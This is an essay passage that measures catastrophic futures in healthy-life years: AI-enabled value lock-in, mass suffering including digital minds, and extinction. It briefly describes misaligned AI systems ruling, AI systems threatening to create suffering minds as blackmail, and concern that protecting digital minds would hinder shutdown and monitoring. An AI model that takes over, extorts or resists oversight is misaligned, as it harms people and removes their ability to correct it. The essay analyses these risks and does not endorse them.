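The new rulers wouldn't need to secure permanent power at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to survive for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to 1,270 years. This would be hard to achieve, because even a 90 percent chance of surviving each period gives the government slightly less than an even chance of surviving all seven. To keep the chance at 90 percent, it would also have to halve its yearly risk of falling each time the period doubles. But the idea explains why the decisive moment could come before anyone has the technology for a permanent regime.

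### A small loss over 1,000 years

Suppose that a locked-in regime makes everyone's life worse by as much as losing a tenth of a healthy year, every year:

8 billion people × 0.1 = 0.8 billion DALYs a year

That is less than a third of the world's disease burden in 2023, though about four times the burden of ischaemic heart disease, the largest single cause. But one year of the regime looks minor compared with the 320 billion DALYs that would be lost if everyone alive died.

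Now suppose that the regime lasts for 1,000 years and the population stays the same:

0.8 billion DALYs × 1,000 years = 800 billion DALYs

This is 2.5 times the loss from everyone's death. The regime's total loss passes 320 billion after 400 years, although no single year is worse than the first.

The 0.1 is an assumption. It could not be estimated from a health survey, because people can be fully healthy under a dictatorship. Asking people about their whole lives instead of their health would help somewhat, but it would fail for citizens whom the regime had designed to be content.

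The 800 billion is also undiscounted, which makes a large difference over such a long period. At the 3 percent discount rate of the original DALY, the regime's total could never exceed about 27 billion DALYs, even if it lasted forever, and 95 percent of that total would fall in the first century. Everyone's death comes to roughly 186 billion at the same rate. For an eternal regime to be worse, each person would have to lose about 0.7 of a healthy year every year. An analyst who discounts at 3 percent has therefore almost decided in advance that lock-in can't be worse than mass death. But it is also reasonable to ask whether a loss in the year 2900 should count fully today.

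The calculation also assumes that the regime survives. If the regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it lasts 100 years on average, and the expected loss is 80 billion DALYs, a quarter of the loss from everyone's death. Without discounting, the regime is worse in expectation than everyone's death only if its yearly chance of falling is below 0.25 percent.

### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

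An analyst who suspects that a harm will last can multiply it by the number of years, as above. This corrects the total only if the analyst already knows that the regime's values are harmful. People often discover much later that they were wrong about what is harmful, and by then a locked-in society can no longer act on what it has learned.

Fixing values or rulers for the very long term is narrower than irreversibility in general. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Death is irreversible too, and DALYs can count the years of life it takes, but they cannot count the loss of a choice that someone might have needed later.

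Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value, or more precisely quasi-option value, since environmental economists also use "option value" for something else. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied it for activities that damage the environment. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear the land next year, but if it clears the forest now, it can't get the same one back later. Preserving the forest is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of timber, crops and wildlife suggests. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this extra value: the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and people can learn something by waiting.

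A small example shows why a yearly count misses the harm of fixing values for the very long term. Suppose a health ministry lets an AI system enforce the country's treatment rules, and can either fix the rules permanently or leave them open to revision. Fixed rules avert 105 million DALYs in each period as long as they are right. Open rules avert 100 million, because doctors spend time arguing about them. There is a 20 percent chance that researchers will discover before the second period that the rules are badly wrong. If they do, fixed rules avert nothing in that period, while open rules can be changed and still avert 100 million.

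| DALYs averted (millions) | First period | Second period, rules right (80%) | Second period, rules wrong (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 105 | 105 | 0 | 189 |
| Open rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Over both periods, open rules are better by 11 million DALYs in expectation, although fixed rules look better by 5 million after the first. The first period's figures can't show the advantage of open rules, because nobody has yet lost any health through the ministry's inability to revise the rules, and there is an 80 percent chance that nobody ever will. Only health is at stake here, so adding freedom and happiness to the count would not correct the error if the count still stopped after one period.

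The OECD chapter warns against treating quasi-option value as one more benefit to add up, so adding a line for irreversibility to the DALY table would not be a sound fix. Quasi-option value comes from comparing decisions, including the decision to wait, so the analyst has to work out what people could learn and what they would then do. Nobody has an estimate for a world government comparable to those for ordinary cases, where the size of the effect varies greatly. In a study of Costa Rican forests discussed in the chapter, option value mattered considerably less than more conventional questions of valuation. But in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a chance to learn came to more than 75 percent of what people would pay on average.

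The option to change course later is also worth little if the people who hold it won't use it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point against focusing on preventing human extinction and leaving moral philosophy to later generations. Thoughtful descendants would probably correct our mistakes, but a cruel or indifferent government could choose never to do so.

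### Doubts that lock-in would last

Every empire so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition, and a sceptic can reasonably expect the same of the next one. MacAskill answers with the analogy of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that history has a stable state to settle into. A better reply is that AI might remove the causes of past collapses. How convincing this is depends on whether all of those causes have been identified.

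The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values can be locked in for the very long term. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change anyway, and that software doesn't age, yet it "consistently rots". The example of firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because they consist of people, who change their minds and can't be restored from a backup. Software is a stronger example, since programs often fail when the world around them changes. A regime that applied the rules of 2040 in 2540 would have the same problem. It could avoid some of this by halting progress in technology and philosophy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but only if no rival kept developing.

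Another doubt is whether machines would be loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents can break the law and undermine a regime from abroad, threats of punishment don't work on them, and they can't feel attached to the regime. The machines would also leave the regime with more redundant and disaffected citizens. This objection is strong if AI systems remain hard to control, but the argument for lock-in assumes that somebody has solved that problem. Finnveden and colleagues add that failing to solve it probably wouldn't bring back ordinary politics, because misaligned AI systems might end up ruling instead.

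The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to the political assumptions of *AGI and Lock-in*. He points out that a key premise has most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a lasting institution, and he finds it utopian to expect something close to world peace while the climate gets worse. Such an agreement is hard to imagine, but a coup in the leading country wouldn't need other governments to agree, and MacAskill expects that rapid AI progress could make one country or alliance far stronger than all the others. Schliesser's other complaint is harder to answer. He thinks MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. China's Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's example of an open period, coincided with the Warring States era, when no empire could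 impose a single set of values.

Rival powers might therefore prevent global lock-in, unless each became unconquerable. MacAskill worries that technology could make defence so much easier than attack that the existing division of power would become fixed. Space settlement could either prevent lock-in or prolong it. Settlers many light years apart might develop different values and escape any central ruler. But if a star system is easy to defend, whoever claims it first could keep it indefinitely, and expeditions that carried the same stored values could keep to them without communicating. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That matters for claims about trillions of years, but the calculation above requires only 1,000.

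Some people who take lock-in seriously also consider the argument incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Claims that lock-in could last millions of years remain speculative, but lasting a few centuries would require much less. Even without AI, chattel slavery in the Americas lasted more than 350 years, close to the 400 years at which the assumed loss exceeds the loss from everyone's death.

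### Rules that perhaps should last

Few people would call it a catastrophe if a future world government made slavery permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues think some basic rights might be worth entrenching, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming dominant later. Germany's constitution already forbids parliament to remove its guarantee of human dignity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes AI-enforced commitments that could last indefinitely. Rivals might use them to guarantee a peace treaty, but a country might also bind itself to retaliate against an attack even when retaliating would hurt it too.

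A permanent rule can be judged by how it affects other people's choices. A ban on slavery stops some people from taking nearly every choice away from others, while a permanent state religion keeps later generations from choosing differently, as they may want to. Many rules both protect and limit choices. A permanent ban on research into deadly viruses, for example, might save billions of lives but also block a cure that nobody has thought of yet.

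MacAskill proposes a long period of reflection in which humanity avoids irreversible steps until it has a much better idea of what it wants. Hanson objects that a body strong enough to stop everyone else from locking in their values could easily lock in its own. Schliesser asks who gave anyone the authority to decide for humanity, and notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values are the effects of conquest. Both criticisms are fair, but doing nothing is also risky, because if democracies decline to entrench anything, someone less scrupulous may entrench something worse. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about global warming, where waiting for better science also allows irreversible damage.

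People also disagree about who could judge locked-in values to be bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines engineers training advanced AI systems in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with fixing the morals of the time. In 1960, England and every American state criminalized sex between men. People today easily see that mistake, but they judge it by today's values. Citizens of a locked-in world would use the locked-in values to judge those same values, and would approve of them.

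It is easier to say what the citizens of a locked-in world have got wrong if there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover. Finnveden and colleagues allow that very different institutions might then converge on similar values, unless they refused to do the philosophy. The case for keeping options open needs only the assumption that some current values may be mistaken and that people could find out. MacAskill relies on this assumption in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, arguing that fixing today's best guesses for ever risks making permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. Someone who thinks there is nothing to find out will see no option value in waiting. They can still object that later generations would have to live by their ancestors' values, but people designed to share those values wouldn't object themselves.

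## Suffering on a very large scale

A locked-in regime could do much worse than cost everyone a tenth of a healthy year, every year. Suppose that it keeps all 8 billion people alive in agony for 40 years. A disability weight can't exceed 1, so each person adds at most one DALY a year:

8 billion people × 1 × 40 years = 320 billion DALYs

This equals the loss from killing everyone. At the highest published disability weight, 0.778, the 40 years of agony come to 249 billion DALYs, so killing everyone looks worse by 71 billion. The gap is much wider in the first year's figures, because killing everyone adds all 320 billion DALYs in that year, while a year of agony for everyone adds at most 8 billion.

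Many people would rather die tonight than spend 40 years under torture, but an analyst who works in DALYs can't record that preference.

### Health scales that go below zero

On the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) scale, full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states worse than death are negative. Many health economists get these values from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each of these, which makes 3,125 possible health states, and a national value set assigns a number to each state.

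The numbers come from interviews with the general public. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from a professional society for health economists, describes how interviewers asked 1,200 adults to value 10 health states each, using a method called the time trade-off. A respondent imagines living for 10 years in a health state and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says 4, the state has a value of 0.4.

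A respondent who would rather die at once than live in the state gets a different question. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives an example. One life consists of 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the bad state, and the other consists only of healthy years. If she finds 5 healthy years just as good as the longer life, she would give up 5 good years to avoid the 10 bad ones, and the value v of the bad state follows:

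5 = 10 + 10v, so v = −0.5

The lowest possible answer is zero healthy years, which gives a value of −1. Someone who would give up 30 healthy years to avoid the state cannot say so, because the question includes only 10. In principle, negative values have no lower limit, and Schneider calls the usual limit of −1 rather arbitrary.

The British survey behind the original EQ-5D values shows how much depends on that limit. Respondents compared immediate death with 10 years of life that began in the bad state and ended in full health. The shortest period in the bad state was three months. Someone who would accept at most three months of it to gain nine and three-quarter years of full health in effect valued the state at −39. The researchers worried that a few such answers would dominate the averages, so they rescaled the negative values, which changed −39 to −0.975.

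National value sets differ a good deal in the value they give to the worst state the questionnaire can describe:

| Country | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|
| Norway | −0.453 |
| United Kingdom | −0.567 |
| United States | −0.573 |
| Germany | −0.661 |
| Hungary | −0.848 |
| Indonesia | −0.865 |
| Uganda | −1.116 |
| Iran | −1.19 |

*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, adopted the British set on 27 August 2026. Clinical papers give several of the others: *Impaired Pre‐Critical Illness Quality of Life in Elderly ICU Patients* (Norway), *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)* (United States), *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* (Germany) and *Population norms for the EQ-5D-5L for Hungary*. The last three come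 from the scores in *Valuation of EQ-5D Health States for Adults* (Sultana, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies. Values can fall below −1 because some researchers use a statistical model that treats −1 as the limit of the questionnaire and estimates how far below it people would have gone.

These differences reflect more than how much each nation fears pain. In an earlier set of values for England alone, the lowest is only −0.285, half the new British figure, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement over severe states mainly to pain. Sultana and colleagues review studies in which the share of negative values ranges from 5.4 percent in the Philippines to 53.6 percent in Iran, and they worry that some respondents didn't understand the task.

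Even a rough negative value makes everyone living in the worst state a greater loss than everyone dying. At the British value of −0.567, a year in the worst state is 1.567 years worse than a year of full health, so 40 years of it for everyone comes to about 501 billion lost healthy years. At −1 the total is 640 billion, and at −39 it is 12.8 trillion, 40 times the loss from everyone's death. None of these figures is an estimate for torture, because the questionnaire's worst state is an illness with extreme problems of every kind, and interviewers did not ask about anything designed to hurt as much as possible.

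*Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that economists needn't tie the scale to death, since they can calculate QALY gains without separating states better than dead from states worse than dead. This makes sense for comparing two painkillers, where only the difference between health states matters. But an analyst comparing agony with mass death has to give death a place on the scale.

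### The case against negative values

Negative values have a disturbing consequence in ordinary medicine. Schneider imagines a patient, Alice, whose condition has a value of −0.1. A new drug would give her 10 more years in the same condition at no extra cost. The drug would produce −1 QALY, equivalent to the loss of one healthy year, so a health service guided by QALYs should withhold it, even if Alice is desperate to live. Schneider concludes that health economists should never value an extra year of anyone's life below zero.

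His main evidence is that outsiders misjudge illness. The old British value set puts 84 of 243 health states below zero. But when researchers in Sweden asked roughly 45,000 people to value their own current health, the lowest value for any state was 0.34.

This is good evidence against letting healthy people decide that Alice's life isn't worth extending. It is much weaker evidence about agony, because people in extreme pain rarely fill in questionnaires, and Schneider doesn't deny that states worse than death exist. He also relies on patients being able to refuse treatment. A prisoner whose captors keep him alive can't refuse, and neither can a digital mind whose owner won't switch it off.

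But Schneider's worry does apply to whole populations. If an analyst gives some people's lives a value below zero, killing them painlessly counts as a benefit. Cheng and colleagues find that 1.2 percent of adults in England live in a state that the new British set values below zero, and many of them presumably want to go on living. The safest use of negative values is probably to show how bad a catastrophe would be for its victims, without treating their deaths as a remedy.

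### Animals and digital minds

A scale with negative values would still leave out every victim who isn't human. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the DALY total includes any worker who falls ill but none of the birds, even if the farmer has to destroy the whole flock. Tables of disease burden also omit the more than 70 billion chickens that people kill for food each year, most of which come from breeds that grow so fast that many birds have trouble walking.

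In 2018 Paul Torgerson and colleagues proposed the zDALY, a version of the DALY that includes livestock losses from diseases that spread between animals and people. It converts the money value of the lost livestock into years of human life, using average income. If people earn $2,000 a year on average and a cow is worth $500, her death counts as a quarter of a year. Because this measures the farmer's loss, a cow who spends six months in pain adds nothing if her price stays the same.

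The possibility that chickens feel nothing is a weak reason to leave them out. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, found strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. A better defence is that a count of human illness is useful for running hospitals. But suffering computer programs would add nothing to such a count, whether there were a million of them or a trillion.

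### How suffering could reach such a scale

The idea of a suffering risk comes from a small group of writers, many of them connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the term its standard definition in 2016. Brian Tomasik had already argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space might multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge. For example, people who love nature might fill other planets with wildlife, and most wild animals die young, often painfully.

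Much of this suffering could be a by-product of some other aim. Tobias Baumann, another of these writers, calls such suffering incidental. The usual comparison is factory farming, where farmers wanted cheap meat and the chickens' pain was a side effect that buyers didn't have to see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two digital versions. In one, trillions of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions because that is efficient. In the other, scientists simulate biological evolution in such detail that they unintentionally create millions of suffering creatures.

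Suffering could also come from conflict between powerful agents, a main subject of Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. For example, one AI system might care about digital minds, and a second might threaten to create billions of minds in agony unless the first hands over its resources. If the first gives in, nobody suffers. But it may have committed itself never to give in, to deter threats. If the second has committed itself to carrying out every threat, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the minds suffer even though both systems would have preferred a deal.

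Baumann has proposed a defence that he calls a surrogate goal. Designers would make the AI system care about preventing something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact size, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A blackmailer could then threaten to make spheres and have just as much leverage, but carrying out the threat would produce only harmless spheres. Nobody knows whether designers could make an advanced system hold such a goal, or whether blackmailers would switch to threatening it.

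The simplest cause of suffering on this scale is cruelty. In a 2020 essay on malevolent actors, Althaus and Baumann worry about leaders such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who combine a hunger for power with sadism or a lack of empathy. With obedient AI systems, such a ruler could hurt far more people for far longer, and if digital minds are possible, could also create them and make them suffer.

Tomasik adds that an AI system with almost the right aims might be more dangerous in this respect than one with completely wrong aims. A system whose aims had nothing to do with people would have little reason to keep them alive, whereas one with slightly wrong aims for them might keep billions alive in horrible conditions. A small mistake of this kind occurred in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a small language model on human ratings. The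 model learned to write the kind of text that raters liked least, and nobody noticed until the training had finished because the researchers were asleep. The mistake was harmless, but it shows how a system that can recognise what people want could end up pursuing the opposite.

### What experts expect from digital minds

The largest of these scenarios depend on whether computer systems can suffer. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They told respondents to ignore any digital minds with a much lower capacity for welfare than a typical human.

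In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent thought it 90 percent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 percent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that the first would exist was 20 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. When asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

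Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the average answer was 4.4, slightly above neutral, and 20 percent expected their total welfare to be negative. Optimists argued that companies could design digital minds to enjoy their work, and that happy ones might be more productive and easier to sell. Pessimists feared that owners would treat them as tools, that designers would care only about usefulness, and that the training itself might hurt. Most respondents expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel.

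Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. But they cite a larger survey of AI researchers that produced a similar date. The median researcher in that survey gave a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050, as did the median member of the American public.

Evidence about existing systems is still indirect. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a workspace that shares information across the whole system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026), Shiller similarly wrote that current systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are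 wrong or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings doesn't settle whether they do, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and their makers can train them to claim or deny having any. With animals, scientists can at least look for nerves like ours and watch whether an injured animal guards its wound.

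### A billion minds

Suppose that there are a billion digital minds, that there is a 10 percent chance that they are sentient, and that if they are, each year of their lives has a value of −0.5. Compared with never running them, the expected loss is:

0.1 × 1 billion × 0.5 = 50 million healthy years a year

This is close to the burden of malaria in 2023.

The number of minds is slightly better supported than the other two inputs. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems that look like minds, based on features such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He leaves open whether they feel anything, so the 10 percent is a separate assumption. It should probably be lower than the median expert's 20 percent estimate that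 any digital mind will exist by 2030, because a typical virtual friend is a weaker candidate than the most promising system in the world.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Low | Yearly loss | High | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | 1% | 5 million | 50% | 250 million |
| Number of minds | 100 million | 5 million | 10 billion | 500 million |
| Value of a year | −0.05 | 5 million | −10 | 1 billion |

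The loss each year ranges from 50,000 healthy years with all three inputs low to 50 billion with all three high, a millionfold difference. The high figure is about 18 times the annual human disease burden. At that rate, digital minds would lose more healthy years in under seven years than humanity would lose if everyone died. At the original figure of 50 million a year, that would take 6,400 years.

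The high values aren't absurd. The essay *Digital Minds*, following Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, points out that electronic circuits are so much faster than nerve cells that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours. A mind that ran at only 20 times human speed, with a value of −0.5 for each year it experienced, would reach −10 in a calendar year. The number of minds also depends partly on the definition of a mind. One AI model on one group of chips might play the virtual friends of a hundred people, and Shiller counts this as a hundred minds. Counting it as one would make the estimated loss a hundredth as large.

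The result depends most on whether the minds' lives are good or bad, which nobody has measured for any AI system. If the minds enjoy their lives at +0.5, the same calculation gives a gain of 50 million healthy years.

### Whether suffering outweighs happiness

A positive total can still include a great deal of suffering. Suppose 10 billion digital minds have good lives, each worth +0.5 a year, and 100 million have terrible lives, each worth −1 a year. The good lives add up to 5 billion and the terrible ones to −0.1 billion, so the total is strongly positive. It would become negative only if suffering were given more than 50 times the weight of happiness.

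Some philosophers hold views known as suffering-focused ethics, which give special priority to preventing suffering. A mild version might count suffering three times as heavily as happiness, which would make no difference here. A stricter version says that happiness can make up for everyday pains, but that no amount of it can make up for agony. The strictest version, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. If the 100 million are in agony, both of the stricter views would call this world a catastrophe despite its 10 billion happy minds.

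Karl Popper made the best-known argument for such views in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another person's pain. A marathon runner who accepts sore legs gets the satisfaction of finishing, but the 100 million get nothing from the happiness of the 10 billion. Supporters also argue that suffering is more urgent, because someone in agony needs rescuing and a contented person doesn't.

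The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Most people find this conclusion monstrous, and it is a serious problem for the strictest view. Its defenders answer that someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally has a similar problem, since he ought to kill everyone if he could replace them with happier beings. Both conclusions are good reasons not to decide what to do by either kind of sum alone. The milder views avoid Smart's objection as long as most lives contain enough happiness.

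A different reply is that the apparent asymmetry is an accident of biology. A predator can end an animal's chances of having more offspring within a minute, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy this. Shulman has suggested that such minds might feel pleasure as intense as any pain, using the same amount of energy. If so, experience of human agony is a poor guide to how pleasure and pain compare in digital minds, although Popper's argument would still apply.

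People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can also worry about suffering risks. Althaus and Gloor stress that nearly every moral view counts enormous suffering as very bad. Disagreement about how to weigh suffering against happiness mainly affects how these risks compare with extinction, which would prevent both.

### Doubts about ranking these risks

One objection is that suffering on this scale is too improbable to include in a ranking. Hardly anyone wants to create billions of minds in agony, and a rich civilisation could probably afford to prevent it. This objection is stronger against deliberate cruelty, which needs an unusual person in an unusually powerful position, than against suffering as a by-product. Factory farming, for example, grew to its present size in rich countries whose people mostly accept that animals feel pain. However, a software company may be able to remove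 suffering from a program cheaply, if it knows how and thinks to check, whereas a farmer can't switch off a chicken's pain.

Others accept that the risk exists but deny that anyone can usefully put a number on it. Two honest analysts could fill in the calculation above and get results that differ by a factor of a million, so digital suffering could rank far below malaria or far above all human disease. The problem is worse when the numbers are very large. Suppose there is one chance in a billion of a quintillion minds losing one healthy year each, every year for 1,000 years. The expected loss is a trillion healthy years, over three times the loss from everyone's death. Nobody can tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, but the second would make the expected loss a thousand times smaller. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets his victim's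 wallet by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly doesn't exist.

This is a good reason to leave digital suffering unranked, but it doesn't justify counting it as zero, which would be right only if digital minds were almost certain never to suffer. Cutting the surveyed experts' 73 percent estimate to a tenth, to allow for their enthusiasm, would still leave about a 7 percent chance that digital minds will one day exist.

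Taking the risk seriously also has drawbacks. Caviola and Saad cite critics who fear that concern for AI systems would leave people worse off, especially if the systems feel nothing, or would let companies blame a program for harm that its makers caused. Protecting digital minds could also make AI less safe for humans. Some of the survey's respondents noted that monitoring an AI system or shutting it down might harm it, and that a rule against doing so would make it harder to control. Others hoped that well-aligned systems would need less coercion. Respondents leaned only slightly in favour of a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. A moratorium would give people time to prepare, but it might also mean that the first digital minds arrive when AI is more powerful and mistakes with them matter more.

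## People who would never be born

The figure of 320 billion DALYs for killing everyone alive today leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether leaving these people out is a terrible mistake or not a mistake at all. Burden-of-disease studies already face a small version of this problem with stillbirths.

### Stillbirths

The Global Burden of Disease study counts almost 90 years of life lost if a baby dies an hour after birth, but none if the baby dies an hour before. *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)*, an ethics paper, explains that the study reports stillbirths separately from the DALY total. It warns that funders who rely on that total may take stillbirths less seriously, so that campaigners have to lobby for attention that other causes of death get automatically.

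Dandona and Solberg (2023), in *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life*, argue that this sharp division fits neither the burden on society nor philosophical accounts of how death harms the one who dies. The division can also distort decisions about care. A midwife who prevents a death during labour averts no DALYs, even though she may use the same skills that would avert many if she revived a newborn. *The cost-effectiveness of a program to reduce intrapartum and neonatal mortality*, a study of a referral hospital in Ghana, estimates DALYs for both kinds of death.

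Researchers who want to include stillbirths disagree about how many years to count, because years of life lost depend on the age at death and a stillborn baby has no age. *Stillbirths* (2019) proposes calculating how far average life expectancy would fall if every stillbirth counted as a life of zero length, then multiplying that fall by the number of live births. Roughly 2 million babies a year are stillborn in the last three months of pregnancy. With 130 million live births and a life expectancy of 73 years, the average falls by about 1.1 years, giving a total of 144 million DALYs. Stillbirth would then rank fourth among causes of DALYs worldwide, just behind stroke.

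In a rival proposal, discussed in the 2019 paper, the loss rises gradually from zero at 28 weeks of pregnancy to a newborn's full loss at birth. If the rise were steady, a death at 34 weeks would count half as much as a death at 40. A third option is to count only the harm to the mother's health, but this produces very low numbers. The choice is also politically awkward, because anyone who assigns lost years to a fetus seems to have taken a position on abortion. The ethics paper's case for better stillbirth records, which both sides can support, is an attempt to avoid that dispute.

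All of these proposals concern a particular child who nearly lived. A person who is never conceived has no date of death, and even the most generous rule for stillbirths would assign them no lost years.

### Universal sterility as a minor health problem

The infertility weight of 0.008 from Salomon and colleagues is for primary infertility, where a couple has never had a live birth. Secondary infertility, where a couple has had a child but can't have another, has a weight of 0.005. *Global, regional and national burden of male infertility in 204 countries* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the 2019 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study still used both weights. The definition covers couples who want a child and have lived together for more than five years without contraception.

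The same weights probably apply in the 2021 edition. *Global, regional, and national burden of infertility attributable to polycystic ovary syndrome* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports cases and years lived with disability for one common cause of infertility. Dividing the years by the cases gives about 0.007 for primary and 0.005 for secondary infertility.

Infertility affected about 55 million men and 110 million women in 2021, according to *Global, regional, and national burden and trends of reproductive-aged male and female infertility* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Because its disability weights are so small, these cases added 919,000 DALYs, less than 2 percent of the burden of malaria.

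Now suppose that everyone on Earth became sterile tomorrow. Even if an analyst gave the higher weight to every infant and great-grandmother, the result would be modest:

8 billion people × 0.008 = 64 million DALYs a year

Diabetes and low back pain each account for more DALYs. Using the upper end of the weight's uncertainty interval, 0.015, would raise the figure to 120 million, still below the total for stroke.

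Sterility would also remove some of the existing burden. Neonatal disorders accounted for 170 million DALYs in 2023, mostly through the deaths of newborns, and within a year there would be no newborns. The world's total would fall by more than infertility had added. Childhood malaria would disappear a few years later. The burden would keep changing as the last generation aged and would reach zero when the last person died.

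Health agencies nevertheless have a good reason to leave possible people out. If every birth that didn't happen counted as 70 lost years, a family planning clinic that prevented 1,000 unwanted pregnancies would seem to destroy 70,000 years of healthy life. Few people want a health ministry to reason like that. But the clinic's patients can have children later, and other people will have children anyway. After universal sterility nobody will, and the rule that works well for clinics gives the very odd answer that the absence of all future generations is no loss.

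### Scheffler's infertility scenario

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler examined a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. Everyone alive will live out a normal life, so there are no early deaths to count. Scheffler still expected most people to find the prospect appalling and to lose interest in much of what they now do.

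Some projects would lose their point. A cancer researcher whose work might produce a treatment in 50 years would have nobody left to treat. Scheffler thought many other activities would also seem less worthwhile, including writing novels, studying history and perhaps even enjoying a good meal. People know that they and everyone they love will die, and mostly carry on with confidence, but they might not if they knew that no strangers would come after them. He concluded that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

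Other philosophers doubted Scheffler's account of how people would react. In comments published with his lectures, Susan Wolf suggested that people might still find it worthwhile to comfort one another, and Harry Frankfurt thought that friendship and music would keep much of their value. Humanity will also die out eventually, yet few people lose their motivation because of it, so the effect of Scheffler's scenario seems to depend on the end coming soon. But someone who expected to go on enjoying music could still think it terrible that one day nobody would be left to hear it.

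An analyst could count some of the despair in DALYs. If all 8 billion people became moderately depressed, at a disability weight of 0.396, they would add about 3.2 billion DALYs a year, more than the entire current burden of disease. But these DALYs would depend on what people believed. A false rumour of universal sterility could cause just as many, and if a government hid real sterility for ten years, the sterility would cause almost none until people found out.

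### Killing 99 percent and killing everyone

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument about extinction at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, whereas the second war would prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

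Counting DALYs leads to the opposite answer. With today's population and 40 years lost per death, the first war causes 316.8 billion DALYs and the second 320 billion, so by this measure killing the last 80 million people makes the outcome only 1 percent worse.

Even that difference eventually reverses. In 2023 the world lost about 0.35 DALYs per person. If the 80 million survivors kept their numbers steady and lost DALYs at the same rate, they would lose 28 million a year. After about 114 years, those losses would exceed the difference of 3.2 billion, and the war that spared them would have the higher total.

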